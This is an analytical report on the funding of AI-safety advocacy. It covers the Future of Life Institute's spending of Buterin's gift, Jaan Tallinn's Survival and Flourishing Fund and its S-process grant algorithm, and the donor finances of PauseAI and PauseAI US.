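The institute's big expansion came in 2025, two years after the pause letter. Total spending rose by about 7 percent in 2024, then multiplied by 2.7 in 2025. Grants almost quadrupled in 2025 and made up 58 percent of that year's budget. Spending on marketing and communications nearly doubled in 2024. It tripled in 2025, reaching 12.5 percent of the budget, as the institute bought advertising and paid online creators.

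Other donors gave $36,821 in 2025, less than a tenth of one percent of what the institute spent. Most advocacy groups have to persuade donors every year that their work is worth funding, but the institute's staff have to persuade their own board and a foundation that most of the same people set up.

It is less clear how long this can last. Lightcone's 2025 payment to the institute equaled 31 percent of Lightcone's total assets at the end of 2022. A charity that wants its endowment to last indefinitely usually spends 4 or 5 percent of it a year. Unless Lightcone's investments have done extremely well or it has received more money, the directors are spending down the gift, which would make sense for people who think the next few years will be decisive.

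Lobbying, as tax law defines it, took up very little of the budget. The institute is a 501(c)(3) that uses the 501(h) formula, and its 2024 spending was high enough for the maximum lobbying allowance of $1 million. Its filing for that year, also on Siviq, reports $401,201 in lobbying, all of it direct. It had reported $89,004 for 2021. The 501(h) limit would be tight for a group the size of PauseAI US, but the institute used less than half of its allowance. It paid contractors far more for other work, including $1.45 million to Mithril Security for research on securing computing hardware and $1.12 million to Bryson Gillette, a communications firm.

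### Whom the institute paid

In 2024 the institute's grants still looked like those of a research funder with broad interests. These were the largest ones it reported to American organizations:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $2,470,096 | Projects at Encode, Tarbell, the Elders and the Collective Intelligence Project, and research on nuclear war |
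| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | $1,500,000 | General support |
| Federation of American Scientists | $750,000 | A study of how AI affects global risk |
| CAF America | $619,861 | University research on the consequences of nuclear war |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $365,000 | Collaboration with an academic AI safety center |
| Foresight Institute | $247,000 | A course on imagining future worlds |

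Encode campaigns for AI regulation, and Tarbell supports journalists who cover AI. The Elders are a group of former heads of state and other public figures. None of the American recipients the institute named that year campaigned mainly for a pause or a ban. A smaller grant of $25,000 went to Future Coalition, a 501(c)(4), to advocate for "human-centered" AI.

The money that passes through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation is harder to follow. In its 2022 filing, Lightcone said it had set up a donor-advised fund there, an account from which a donor recommends grants to other charities. Lightcone put $10 million into the account that year. The filing lists the community foundation as the recipient but not the groups that eventually got the money.

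The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* lists a more unusual selection, though it covers only part of the year's giving, since many other grants came through the institute's calls for proposals. One grant supports Organized Intelligence, a religious initiative in Utah that brings people together to discuss the ethical and spiritual side of AI. Another funds "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", a project at a research institute that works on marriage, parenting and child well-being. A third pays HITRECORD, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's production company, to make online content about the risks and opportunities of AI.

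The same page includes grants that Open Philanthropy might plausibly have made:

- the Talos Fellowship, which helps people start careers in European AI policy
- CARMA, a group that researches ways to lower the risks of very powerful AI and promotes its findings
- another round of general support for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI
- the Foresight Institute's Existential Hope program, which develops positive visions of future technology

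The institute also supported "Unmasking AI", a journalistic investigation of the AI industry and its relationship with governments. The institute says it has no editorial control over the reporting.

The page does not give the size of these grants, so the religious and family projects could have received a large share of the $26.7 million or very little. The projects do fit the institute's political strategy. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) says that reducing extreme risks "requires a strong and diverse community" and that staff saw room to expand their grantmaking. Such diversity is useful to a campaign that wants a law, because a member of Congress who has little interest in what AI researchers think may still care about the views of churches and parents' groups at home. The campaign is also harder to dismiss as a single faction when its supporters dislike each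 other's politics.

Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, the Catholic theologian Paolo Benanti and Gordon-Levitt were among the many people who signed the institute's October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. In March 2026 the institute organized the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which also calls for prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe. Its backers included the Progressive Democrats of America, a teachers' union (the American Federation of Teachers) and the Congress of Christian Leaders. By September more than a million people had signed. It is hard to know how much the grants contributed, since many of these people and organizations had their own reasons to be wary of AI companies. Still, building such a broad coalition was a very different approach from that of Open Philanthropy, which mostly paid for expertise that officials could draw on.

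Funding unfamiliar groups also carries risks. Before the pause letter, the institute offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right Swedish online newspaper, and then withdrew the offer. Tegmark said that the institute had learned of the paper's positions only while vetting the grant, some months after making the offer. The Swedish press reported the episode in January 2023. Moskovitz worried about this sort of embarrassment. A charity that relied on annual donations might have lost some of them over it, but the institute already had its money.

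### The grant to PauseAI

PauseAI, the Dutch foundation, received €422,961 from the institute in 2025. At $1.13 to the euro, roughly that year's average rate, this is about $478,000, or 1.8 percent of the institute's $26.7 million in grants. The share stays below 2 percent at any 2025 exchange rate.

The grant was large for PauseAI but small for the institute, which spent about twelve times as much on its own marketing and communications. The Buterin money therefore supported restraint advocacy mostly through the institute's own campaigns, and only slightly through grants to groups already calling for a pause.

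### Buterin's objections

In March 2026 Buterin wrote on X that his gift did not mean he agreed with what the institute was now doing. He said he had liked a plan that addressed biological and nuclear dangers as well as AI, and included work for peace and better public knowledge, but that the institute had since turned to cultural and political action. He wrote that the institute justified the change on the grounds that the approach of artificial general intelligence had changed the situation since 2021, and that somebody had to counter the lobbying money of the large AI companies.

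Buterin's main worry was that large, well-funded political campaigns easily go wrong. They can provoke a backlash or unintentionally solve a problem in a way that is "both authoritarian and fragile." One example was rules that make AI models or biological synthesis tools refuse dangerous requests. He argued that people can work around such refusals, and that governments might respond by banning open-source systems or letting one approved company take over development. He wrote that such approaches "make the rest of the world your enemy." He preferred to fund defensive technology, and had recently committed about $40 million to secure hardware and related systems, nearly as much as the institute's total spending in 2025.

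His account is right about the direction of the change but overstates how complete it was. The institute was still paying for research on nuclear war in 2024. Together with Lightcone, it has given more than $16 million to the Improve the News Foundation, partly for work described in the filings as "truth-finding tools", which seems close to the work on public knowledge that he had liked. Spending on direct lobbying also remained small. But the rapid growth in marketing supports his view that the institute now puts much more effort into changing public opinion and the law.

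His objections apply better to some of the institute's demands than to others. A ban on superintelligence does not rely on models refusing bad requests, and it would not favor one company if it applied to all of them. But to enforce it, governments would need to know who is training large models and be able to stop them, perhaps including people who develop open-source systems, and those powers could outlast the danger or serve other purposes. The institute's supporters could answer that defensive technology helps only if it arrives in time. Aguirre, who runs the institute, had said in October 2025 that "time is running out" and that superintelligence might be one or two years away. Someone who shares that forecast will probably accept the political risks Buterin describes, but if superintelligence is further off, his $40 million for defensive technology looks like the better choice.

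### A gift without conditions

The institute describes Buterin's gift as unconditional and says that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. He could criticize the institute but could not take back the money or stop the next campaign. Good Ventures, by contrast, can stop funding a kind of work whenever it likes, as it did in 2024, so its grantees have a reason to avoid upsetting it. The institute has much less reason to worry about upsetting Buterin, because it received his whole gift at once.

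Buterin may have attached no conditions partly because he underestimated the gift. He thought he was giving $10 million to $25 million in tokens that might soon be worthless. If he had known it was half a billion dollars, he might have spread the gift over several years or limited how the institute could use it.

Moskovitz had argued that critics hold donors responsible for what their grantees do later, whatever the formal arrangements. Buterin's post supports this, since he felt he had to disown the institute's politics almost five years after giving up any say in them. Moskovitz responded to similar discomfort by stopping his funding for some kinds of work, which hurt the groups that depended on him. The institute, by contrast, lost no funding when Buterin spoke out.

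The size of this unconditional gift also means that no major outside donor can force the directors to reconsider by withholding next year's money if they misjudge the politics of AI. The five board members have control, and two of them were listed as independent in the 2024 filing. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark are married. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a past donor as well as a director. An earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* named him as the one exception to its statement that donors do not influence the institute's positions. The current version adds that he has one of five votes and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other members.

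The institute refuses money from governments, large technology companies and any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, naming Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The rule reflects a change in its circumstances, because Musk funded its first research grants with a $10 million donation in 2015. It now gives up very little by refusing such money, since it does almost no fundraising. But the policy protects it from the suspicion that Elmore voiced about Open Philanthropy. Buterin's fortune came from cryptocurrency, so his gift did not depend on the value of any AI company.

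The published rule concerns money from companies and does not mention their founders and employees as individuals. That omission will matter more as Anthropic's staff begin to give away their fortunes. The rule also does not address ties other than donations. For example, Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders and a director on its 2024 filing, has worked as a research scientist at DeepMind.

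## Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, one of the Future of Life Institute's five board members, also gives away his own fortune. He is an Estonian engineer who became a technology investor after Skype. In *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, Kahn (2020) thought Tallinn had arguably done more about the danger of AI than any other technology investor, though he was much less famous than Elon Musk.

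Much of Tallinn's giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which dates from 2019. The fund organizes the evaluation of applications and recommends grants, most of which Tallinn pays for. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* puts the total at more than $152 million. Tallinn has said that about half of his philanthropy is missing from the fund's public list, so he may have given campaign groups money that the figures below leave out.

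### An investor in Anthropic

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists the restrictions on AI that Tallinn wants to support: certification of data centers, speed limits, liability laws, labeling requirements, veto committees and off-switches. He also wants to fund constructive work, such as AI for healthcare and safety controls built into hardware. A government could use several of these measures to carry out a pause, but the list does not include campaigning for one. One critic told him that the restrictions were too soft and complicated to put real pressure on companies, and that he should help local residents who oppose new data centers. Tallinn replied that the list was more than a year old and badly needed an update.

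Tallinn also invested in Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, as did Moskovitz. He hesitated because investing would signal approval, and he talked it over with Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI. He does not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined, since the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere. He describes his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety.

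Tallinn defends this policy as a kind of insurance. If AI advances quickly, his shares rise, and he has more to give away when he thinks the world needs it most. But campaigners for a pause would rather have the money earlier, before the companies become rich and powerful, and in those years Tallinn had difficulty turning his holdings into cash. That should now be easier. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) puts Anthropic's value at $1.6 trillion after its first week on the stock market in November 2026. At that price, 0.1% of the company is worth $1.6 billion, about ten times what the fund had distributed, by Longterm Wiki's count.

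In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes both depend heavily on AI. Tallinn has a stake in Anthropic, so a law that stopped the company from training new models would probably cost him a lot of money. Elmore blamed this sort of conflict for Open Philanthropy's refusal, but Tallinn funded some of her early work anyway.

### How the S-process works

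The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a method it calls the S-process, short for "Simulation Process", to turn several evaluators' numerical estimates into grant amounts. The fund says a round takes six to eight months.

To be considered in a funding round, an applicant normally needs to have first received a speculation grant, which is usually small and arrives within about a month of approval. Speculators, chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers, approve these grants. Evaluators must at least skim every application that has received one. They can add others, but over 95 percent of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant.

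The round itself has four steps:

1. Each evaluator estimates how useful a further dollar would be to each applicant, depending on how much the applicant already has. The evaluators discuss their estimates and revise them.
2. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the evaluators, stating how much he values letting each of them direct a further dollar.
3. An algorithm lets the evaluators take turns. At each turn, it sends some money wherever that evaluator thinks it would do the most good.
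4. Tallinn looks at the result and adjusts the amounts if he disagrees.

Tallinn can also act on his own. In 2023, before the round had ended, he gave $1 million to the MIT research group of his fellow board member Max Tegmark, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement (2023). The process itself supported only $223,000.

Since 2024 the evaluators have worked in three groups, with six in the Main Track and three each in the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. Freedom Track evaluators look for ways to keep AI from concentrating authority, and Fairness Track evaluators look for ways to use AI to help people with little power. Evaluators in any track can recommend any eligible application. The fund also added a "synthetic mean", a simulated evaluator that uses the average of the other evaluators' estimates.

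In 2025 Tallinn began offering part of the money as matching pledges, which a group could collect only by raising money from other donors. Each group chose its own rate, between 25 cents and $4 of Tallinn's money for every outside dollar. The Flourishing Future Foundation could claim a $270,000 pledge by raising $90,000, while the Centre for the Governance of AI had to raise almost $2.8 million to claim $696,000. Groups that accepted pledges scored better in the algorithm because it counted the outside money they would have to raise.

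### Two evaluators and two applicants

Suppose a funder has $300,000 for a campaign group and a research laboratory, and two evaluators, Ruth and Omar. Ruth likes the campaign group. Omar thinks it is useless. They score the value of each successive $50,000 as follows:

| | First $50,000 | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth on the campaign group | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
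| Ruth on the laboratory | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Omar on the campaign group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Omar on the laboratory | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The funder trusts Ruth a little more than Omar. He rates the value of letting Ruth direct each successive $50,000 portion at 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, and of letting Omar do so at 8, 7, 6 and 5. He can afford six portions, so he chooses the six with the highest ratings, which gives Ruth four and Omar two.

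Ruth goes first and gives $50,000 to the campaign group. Omar gives $50,000 to the laboratory. Each then does the same again. Omar has used up his share, and Ruth has two $50,000 portions left. She values the campaign group's third and fourth portions at 6 and 4, and the laboratory's next one at 1, so she gives both to the campaign group. The campaign group ends up with $200,000 and the laboratory with $100,000, unless the funder changes the amounts.

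If the funder had averaged the scores instead, each applicant would have received $150,000. If he had required both evaluators to approve every grant, the campaign group would have received nothing. The S-process helps applicants who divide opinion. The fund intends this, and says the system generally favors applications that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everyone likes.

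Suppose a synthetic mean has another $50,000 to give after Ruth and Omar have finished. The average score is 1 for the campaign group's fifth portion and 3 for the laboratory's third, so the money goes to the laboratory. The campaign group gets nothing from the synthetic mean, even though its first $50,000 had an average score of 5. A zero in the synthetic mean's column of the fund's tables can therefore mean that an enthusiast has already given the group enough.

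### What went to advocacy

The table shows the fund's awards to groups that campaign on AI policy. It leaves out think tanks and research organizations, some of which also advise legislators. The 2024 and 2025 amounts come from the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

| Recipient | Second half of 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
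|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | $20,000 | – | – |
| Holly Elmore's moratorium campaign | $88,900 | – | – |
| Colbourn AGI Moratorium | $30,000 | – | – |
| MIRI | – | $54,000 | $1,607,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $600,000 | $1,621,000 | $772,000 |
| Campaign for Responsible AI | $250,000 | – | – |
| Center for AI Policy | – | $288,000 | – |
| AI Policy Institute | – | $142,000 | $1,635,000 |
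| Encode | – | $50,000 | $516,000 |
| **Total for these groups** | **$988,900** | **$2,155,000** | **$4,530,000** |
| **Total for the round** | **$21.29 million** | **$19.01 million** | **$34.33 million** |
| **Share** | **5 percent** | **11 percent** | **13 percent** |

The 2023 total is what the fund expected to pay out, including some speculation grants that exceeded the final recommendations. The 2024 and 2025 totals include only recommendations. The fund expected to pay out $19.86 million for 2024 and $34.92 million for 2025.

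The 2023 total also includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a faster program that ran at the same time with its own evaluators. Tallinn was the largest funder of both. Lightspeed made its decisions first, and the fund took them into account to avoid accidentally giving an applicant too much. All three grants to people campaigning for a pause or moratorium came from Lightspeed, and the fund's own evaluators added nothing to them. The three grants added up to $138,900, less than 1 percent of the 2023 total. The round in the first half of 2023 supported no such campaigns. Its largest award, $3.2 million, went to a team at the Alignment Research Center that tests AI models.

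In 2024 most of the advocacy money went to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. It had already received $1.12 million of its award as a speculation grant. Tallinn gave it another $1 million that year through the Initiative Committee, the fund's channel for grants outside the S-process. He gave $300,000 the same way to the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI. PauseAI US applied unsuccessfully in 2024 and complained on Manifund that the main round "did us dirty".

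In a special 2024 round, Tallinn also funded work on chips with built-in controls, which regulators might one day use to restrict how people train or run large models. He gave about $2.7 million and the Future of Life Institute added $1 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants. Both amounts are far larger than MIRI's $54,000. Hardware controls would be useful for enforcing a pause, but they also appeal to people who only want to monitor companies or keep chips away from rivals, so paying for them does not commit Tallinn to a pause campaign.

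Of the three rounds, the 2025 round gave the most to advocacy, although advocacy was still a minor part of it. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that AI work of all kinds received about $29 million. The published table, which lists most but not all of the awards, shows none to PauseAI or ControlAI. This is good evidence, but not proof, that neither got a large grant. Tallinn did not fund everything the evaluators liked, and Survival and Flourishing Fund staff published additional recommendations for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

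### MIRI's award in 2025

MIRI's award was almost thirty times as large in 2025 as in 2024. The Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000 of the $1,607,000 total, or 97 percent, and the Main Track recommended the other $46,000. Nothing came from the Fairness Track or the synthetic mean. The Freedom Track's three evaluators were Nell Watson, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and a third person who chose to stay anonymous. The fund publishes totals for each track but not for each evaluator, so one of the three may have been responsible for the track's entire recommendation.

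Watson and Mowshowitz had also been on the Freedom Track in 2024, when it recommended only $54,000 for MIRI. One reason for the increase is that the track had much more money. It recommended $13.99 million in total in 2025, up from $3.29 million the year before and well above the $2 million to $4 million the fund had expected. Tallinn presumably put a high value on the judgment of at least one of the track's members. MIRI's share of the track's money also rose, from under 2 percent to 11 percent. Either an evaluator had become more favorable to MIRI, or the anonymous member was new and liked it more.

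The Freedom Track was a slightly odd source for this money, because MIRI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, and they would need considerable powers to enforce a ban. But a supporter could argue that a company with a superintelligent AI would be the worst concentration of power. The track labels also meant little in practice, because evaluators often funded applications outside their track's theme.

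Encode depended on the same three people, who recommended $504,000 of its $516,000. Two other groups had broader support: the AI Policy Institute, with $958,000 from the Main Track and $584,000 from the Freedom Track, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, with $445,000 and $228,000. Both would still have received large awards from either track alone, but MIRI would have lost nearly all of its award without the Freedom Track.

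MIRI also had to raise money from other donors in its year-end fundraiser before it could collect. The announcement describes $1,392,000 of the award as a one-to-one matching pledge with a deadline of December 31, 2025. The remaining $215,000 was a speculation grant. The fund's later list marks the whole $1,607,000 as matching money, so the speculation grant was apparently conditional too. The matching requirement gave ordinary donors some check on the enthusiasm of a few evaluators, because Tallinn would have kept the pledged money if nobody else had given to MIRI.

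MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares, were both evaluators on the round's Main Track. The fund published their names and the amount each track recommended, which show that nearly all of MIRI's award came from a track they were not on. The announcement does not mention any rule about evaluators judging their own organizations, so the $46,000 from the Main Track could have come entirely from its four other evaluators or partly from Bourgon and Soares.

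Putting Bourgon and Soares on a different track was only a partial safeguard. Evaluators discussed applications together and could talk to Tallinn privately, and he already knew Soares well enough to have sought his views on Anthropic. Bourgon and Soares also helped decide how much MIRI's competitors received. The Main Track recommended $251,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, which was to receive half of its money through MIRI. This does not show that they influenced MIRI's award, and judging by the pattern of the numbers, they probably did not increase it much. A published recusal rule and a breakdown by evaluator would have settled the question.

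Evaluators who object to an award can have the fund mark it as controversial. In 2025 they did this to two awards, neither for AI advocacy, and nobody publicly objected to funding MIRI.

### Grants to lobbying groups

The fund's 2026 application rules require a nonprofit to have charity status or a fiscal sponsor that has it. Taken literally, this would exclude many 501(c)(4)s. Yet Tallinn's 2024 awards included $288,000 directly to a 501(c)(4), the Center for AI Policy. The rules set no separate limit on the size of grants to these groups.

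In 2023 the fund listed no receiving charity for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and assigned nearly all of the recommended $420,000 to Survival and Flourishing Corp, a related company. That company had already made a $600,000 speculation grant, which replaced the smaller recommendation.

Tallinn can fund lobbying more easily than an American foundation can, because the tax on foundations' lobbying does not apply to an individual giving his own money. If he owes no US income tax, he also has no use for the deduction he would give up by choosing a 501(c)(4) over a charity. So legal obstacles probably don't explain why he gave campaigners so little in 2023 and 2024.

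### The 2026 round

Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder in 2026. The awards listed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round that year total about $63 million, with $34 million from Tallinn (including $9 million in matching pledges) and $29 million from Moskovitz.

PauseAI Global, the international group that operates through the Dutch foundation, received $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz. PauseAI's German branch received $38,000 from Tallinn. In 2023, PauseAI had received $20,000 of Tallinn's money. The new award is about three times what the Future of Life Institute gave PauseAI in 2025.

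The list has no awards for PauseAI US, ControlAI, the AI Policy Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund or Encode. It also has none for MIRI's own work, although two research projects received money through MIRI. Some of these groups may not have applied. The PauseAI awards make up only 2.4 percent of the round, so advocacy's share fell even though PauseAI received far more than in 2023. The evaluators change from round to round, and the fund warns applicants that past support does not guarantee more. This makes it risky for a campaign group to hire permanent staff based on one good year of funding.

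Moskovitz's $480,000 grant is harder to reconcile with his caution in 2024, when he expected critics to blame him even for grants that an independent body had chosen. Two years later he accepted an independent body's recommendation to fund a protest group. He may have changed his mind about pause campaigns, or he may have been willing to trust these evaluators with a small part of his money. The grant was less than 2 percent of what he gave in the round.

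## PauseAI and PauseAI US: small donors, then a large one

Tallinn's and Moskovitz's 2026 awards went to PauseAI, the international group, not to PauseAI US, which has its own staff and accounts. People often confuse the two. When PauseAI's leaders asked for donations in mid-2026, one reader said nobody could judge the group without knowing what PauseAI US had done. The leaders replied that PauseAI US was a separate entity and promised to explain the groups' shared history later.

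The two groups also spend money differently. In late 2024 PauseAI had no full-time employees. Joep Meindertsma ran it alongside his own company, and he wanted to pay volunteers small stipends. PauseAI US had three full-time employees, one of them a lobbyist, and Holly Elmore wanted to spend donations on salaries. She told a donor who was choosing between the groups that hers was better run and closer to the AI companies, but admitted she was biased.

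### PauseAI's donors

PauseAI's public donor list shows €715,000 received between 2023 and December 2025, a total that Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI* also reports.

| Donor | Amount | Share of total | Share without the institute's grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (2025) | €422,961 | 59 percent | – |
| Greg Colbourn | €95,000 | 13 percent | 33 percent |
| Conjointly | €83,000 | 12 percent | 28 percent |
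| Everyone else | about €114,000 | 16 percent | 39 percent |

PauseAI raised about €292,000 in more than two and a half years, not counting the institute's grant. Some of that money may have come after the grant, later in 2025. Colbourn, a British donor, and Conjointly, a market research company, gave 61 percent of the €292,000. So even in its early years PauseAI got most of its money from two donors, though both gave small amounts by the standards of a foundation.

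Donors had few financial accounts to check. PauseAI said the foundation's first bookkeeping period ran from February 2024 to the end of 2025, so its first annual report was not due until mid-2026.

PauseAI cost very little to run at first. In an early roadmap, it reported about €90,000 in the bank and almost no paid staff. It had given volunteers more than €40,000 in microgrants for their own projects. Google, whose AI offices PauseAI has marched on, also granted it up to $10,000 a month in free advertising, which the company offers to charities in general. If PauseAI used the full allowance, a year of this advertising was worth more than everything Colbourn gave.

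At the end of 2025 the group was still raising money in small amounts. PauseAI (2025) asked supporters for €21,000, a twentieth of the institute's grant, to pay volunteers €175 a month. That would cover ten people for a year.

That December, Maxime Fournes took over from Meindertsma as head of PauseAI. Fournes had worked full-time and unpaid for two years, mostly building the French branch. The group also hired an executive team and several national organizers. By mid-2026 its leaders were warning that the money would run out in October. They said PauseAI had operated on less than $600,000 since 2023. The donor list shows roughly $808,000, but the two figures are consistent if part of the institute's grant was paying for 2026.

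The leaders described what they would do with three levels of funding:

- With $300,000 a year, PauseAI could keep its executive team and hold two training conferences.
- With about $1 million, it could hire more organizers and a policy director, and start chapters in Asia.
- With about $3.5 million, it could also run its first paid campaigns and give its chapters roughly ten times as much money.

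The $1,497,000 from Tallinn and Moskovitz would last about five years at the lowest level or a year and a half at the middle one. It also reduced PauseAI's dependence on the Future of Life Institute, but less than it seems to, because Tallinn is on the institute's board. Counting the 2025 donor list and the new awards, but no other gifts in 2026, about 65 percent of all the money PauseAI has received came from Tallinn or the institute.

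PauseAI's branches share its financial troubles. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, and the international group paid for all of it until June 2026, after which the branch had to find its own donors. It had raised about £5,000 by that month, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, an appeal by the branch's director.

### PauseAI US

Elmore started with a crowdfunding page. In *Organizing to pause the development of AI*, she proposed letter-writing parties and reminders to call senators, and told donors she would work out her methods as she went. She could leave her job because people from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to charity, sent her between about $400 and $10,000 each. She recalls that these donors did not need a tax deduction. Her Lightspeed grant also went to her as an individual. Foundations became a realistic source of money only after Manifund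 agreed to be her fiscal sponsor.

She also subsidized PauseAI US by going without some of her salary when the group could not afford it and donating part of what it owed her. The group's early accounts therefore understate what its work cost.

In the autumn of 2024, PauseAI US had only enough money to last until the end of the year. It had received several speculation grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Elmore was surprised when it got nothing in the main round. She appealed for $150,000 to cover the first half of 2025. She based this on an annual budget of $260,000 for salaries, about $24,000 for running costs and up to $15,000 for events.

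The appeal on Manifund raised exactly $100,000 in twelve donations, including $90,000 from Colbourn. The next largest donation was $5,000, and the median was $450. Without Colbourn's donation, the appeal would have paid for about two weeks of work. Other people gave directly to the group, which had revenue of $288,319 in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki.

PauseAI US later cut ties with Manifund because the platform had hired Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud in the FTX case.

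By late 2025 the group's finances had improved. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* (2025), Elmore projected an annual budget of $440,000, nearly 50% more than the 2024 plan, for a staff of three. She hoped to raise $1 million in 2026. When a reader suggested that the big funders were not excited about her group, she replied that it had many funders, including the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. She thought it was probably in better shape than charities funded entirely by Open Philanthropy.

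Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a $200,000 grant to raise public awareness and build community engagement, about 45 percent of the projected budget. The institute published the grant in May 2026, but Elmore had named the institute as a funder in 2025, so the money may have arrived earlier. PauseAI US still relies on small appeals for some purchases. When it sought $10,000 for software to help supporters call their representatives, nine people gave $6,375.

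### Why individuals gave

Colbourn had himself campaigned for a moratorium on a grant from the 2023 Lightspeed round. He thought humanity was unlikely to survive the next five to ten years without a global moratorium, and he was disappointed that all the big AI safety funders still focused on technical work. "There's no point being rich when the world ends," he wrote, and he urged others with a million or more to give similar amounts.

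He gave a single bitcoin. Manifund helped him donate the coin itself, and he calculated that this let him give about 32 percent more than if he had sold it first. Britain taxes large capital gains at 24 percent, so if he had bought the coin for almost nothing, a sale would have left him with 76 percent of its value, and 100 divided by 76 is about 1.32.

Colbourn's gifts to the two PauseAI groups came to almost $200,000, more than the Lightspeed round had given all pause and moratorium campaigners combined.

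Michael Dickens also chose to donate to PauseAI US. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), he ranked it second of 28 organizations after spending an hour or two on each. He planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US and $5,000 each to PauseAI and his first choice, a very small project that tests messages about AI risk. If the 2024 revenue figure includes both his gift and Colbourn's, the two donors supplied about 42 percent of PauseAI US's income that year.

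Dickens did not expect researchers to learn how to control superintelligent AI in time. He guessed that this would cost about $100 billion and that the world would spend about $1 billion. A donation to research makes the difference only if total spending ends up very close to the amount needed. Both guesses are very uncertain, so this could happen despite the hundredfold gap between them. If each has a standard deviation of a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale, the chance that spending turns out to be enough is about 8 percent. Research is therefore unlikely to succeed but could still be worth funding.

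When Dickens put his own estimates into a model, policy work came out about three times as valuable per dollar as research. More pessimistic estimates made the ratio far larger. The ratio fell below one, favoring research, if he assumed a nearly even chance that researchers would succeed without government help. Dickens admitted that he had decided to fund policy before he built the model, so the model shows which assumptions his choice depends on but isn't independent support for that choice.

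He chose protests because hardly anyone else was paying for them. Institutional funders disliked protests, which he thought made them a better opportunity for people like him. He also avoided groups that Open Philanthropy had funded, because he distrusted its judgment on AI policy.

In a comment on Elmore's 2024 appeal, a potential donor objected that if several professional funders have looked at a group and declined, their refusals may be a warning. With enough potential donors, somebody will usually overestimate a project, and that person is the most likely to fund it. One donor's enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence of a group's quality. But the refusals are also weaker evidence than they seem if the funders shared the same friends or the same fear of bad publicity, because their judgments were then less independent.

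In late 2024, the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, held a vote in which users ranked charities to decide how to divide a pool of donations. The results gave a rough measure of opinion among ordinary members. Elmore argued that her group, PauseAI US, might not survive without the money, whereas its main rival, an animal welfare fund, would. PauseAI US finished just below the places that won money, though some readers of the discussion donated to it separately. Elmore concluded that the hours she spent answering questions had been worth it financially but had persuaded few people, and she did not enter the next year. By then she no longer considered herself part of effective altruism.

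### Small protests and a blunt demand

PauseAI's protests are small. By early 2025, the largest one in Britain had drawn fewer than 50 people. In February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in what the organizers called the largest protest ever held about AI risk alone. Only about half of them came with PauseAI, and the rest came with Pull the Plug, a group concerned about the harm AI already does.

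According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, attendance has doubled about every seven months, and the branch hopes to see a million people march in Westminster. Growing from 300 people to a million would take nearly twelve doublings, so at the current rate the march would happen around the end of 2032. The branch thinks superintelligence may be only a few years away, and it is counting on a serious but survivable AI disaster to bring people out sooner.

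Elmore blames part of the problem on her critics, saying effective altruists stayed away from the protests and then used the low turnout to dismiss the idea of a pause. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* blames the message, arguing that protests about future superintelligence, with hedged demands, have limited appeal.

Dickens studied the research on protests in 2025 and became fairly confident that peaceful demonstrations help. But the good studies covered nationwide protests, and he found no good evidence on small ones. He counted the lack of visible results so far as weak evidence against PauseAI US, but still planned to give it $40,000 that year. He had come to think its most valuable work might be getting supporters to write to Congress, for example to oppose a ten-year ban on AI regulation. He also wrote that no grantmaker supported the group, which Elmore's list of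 funders contradicts.

It is harder to tell whether calling for a pause helps or hurts milder proposals. PauseAI's supporters think it makes those proposals look reasonable. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, argued the opposite in a 2024 reply to Dickens. He suspected that the outcome would depend mostly on how much effort AI companies put into safety when progress was fastest. That might come down to a meeting at which executives chose between giving 10 and 20 percent of their AI systems to safety research. If campaigners had led the executives to associate safety with the companies' enemies, they might choose 10 percent, and a few extra laws would not make up for the difference. Alexander did not reject all activism, but he preferred campaigns that achieved a lot relative to the goodwill they lost.

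Dickens said the comment had made him less certain, but he noted that it assumed the technical problem is fairly easy, progress will be gradual enough for such meetings to matter, and executives are open to persuasion.

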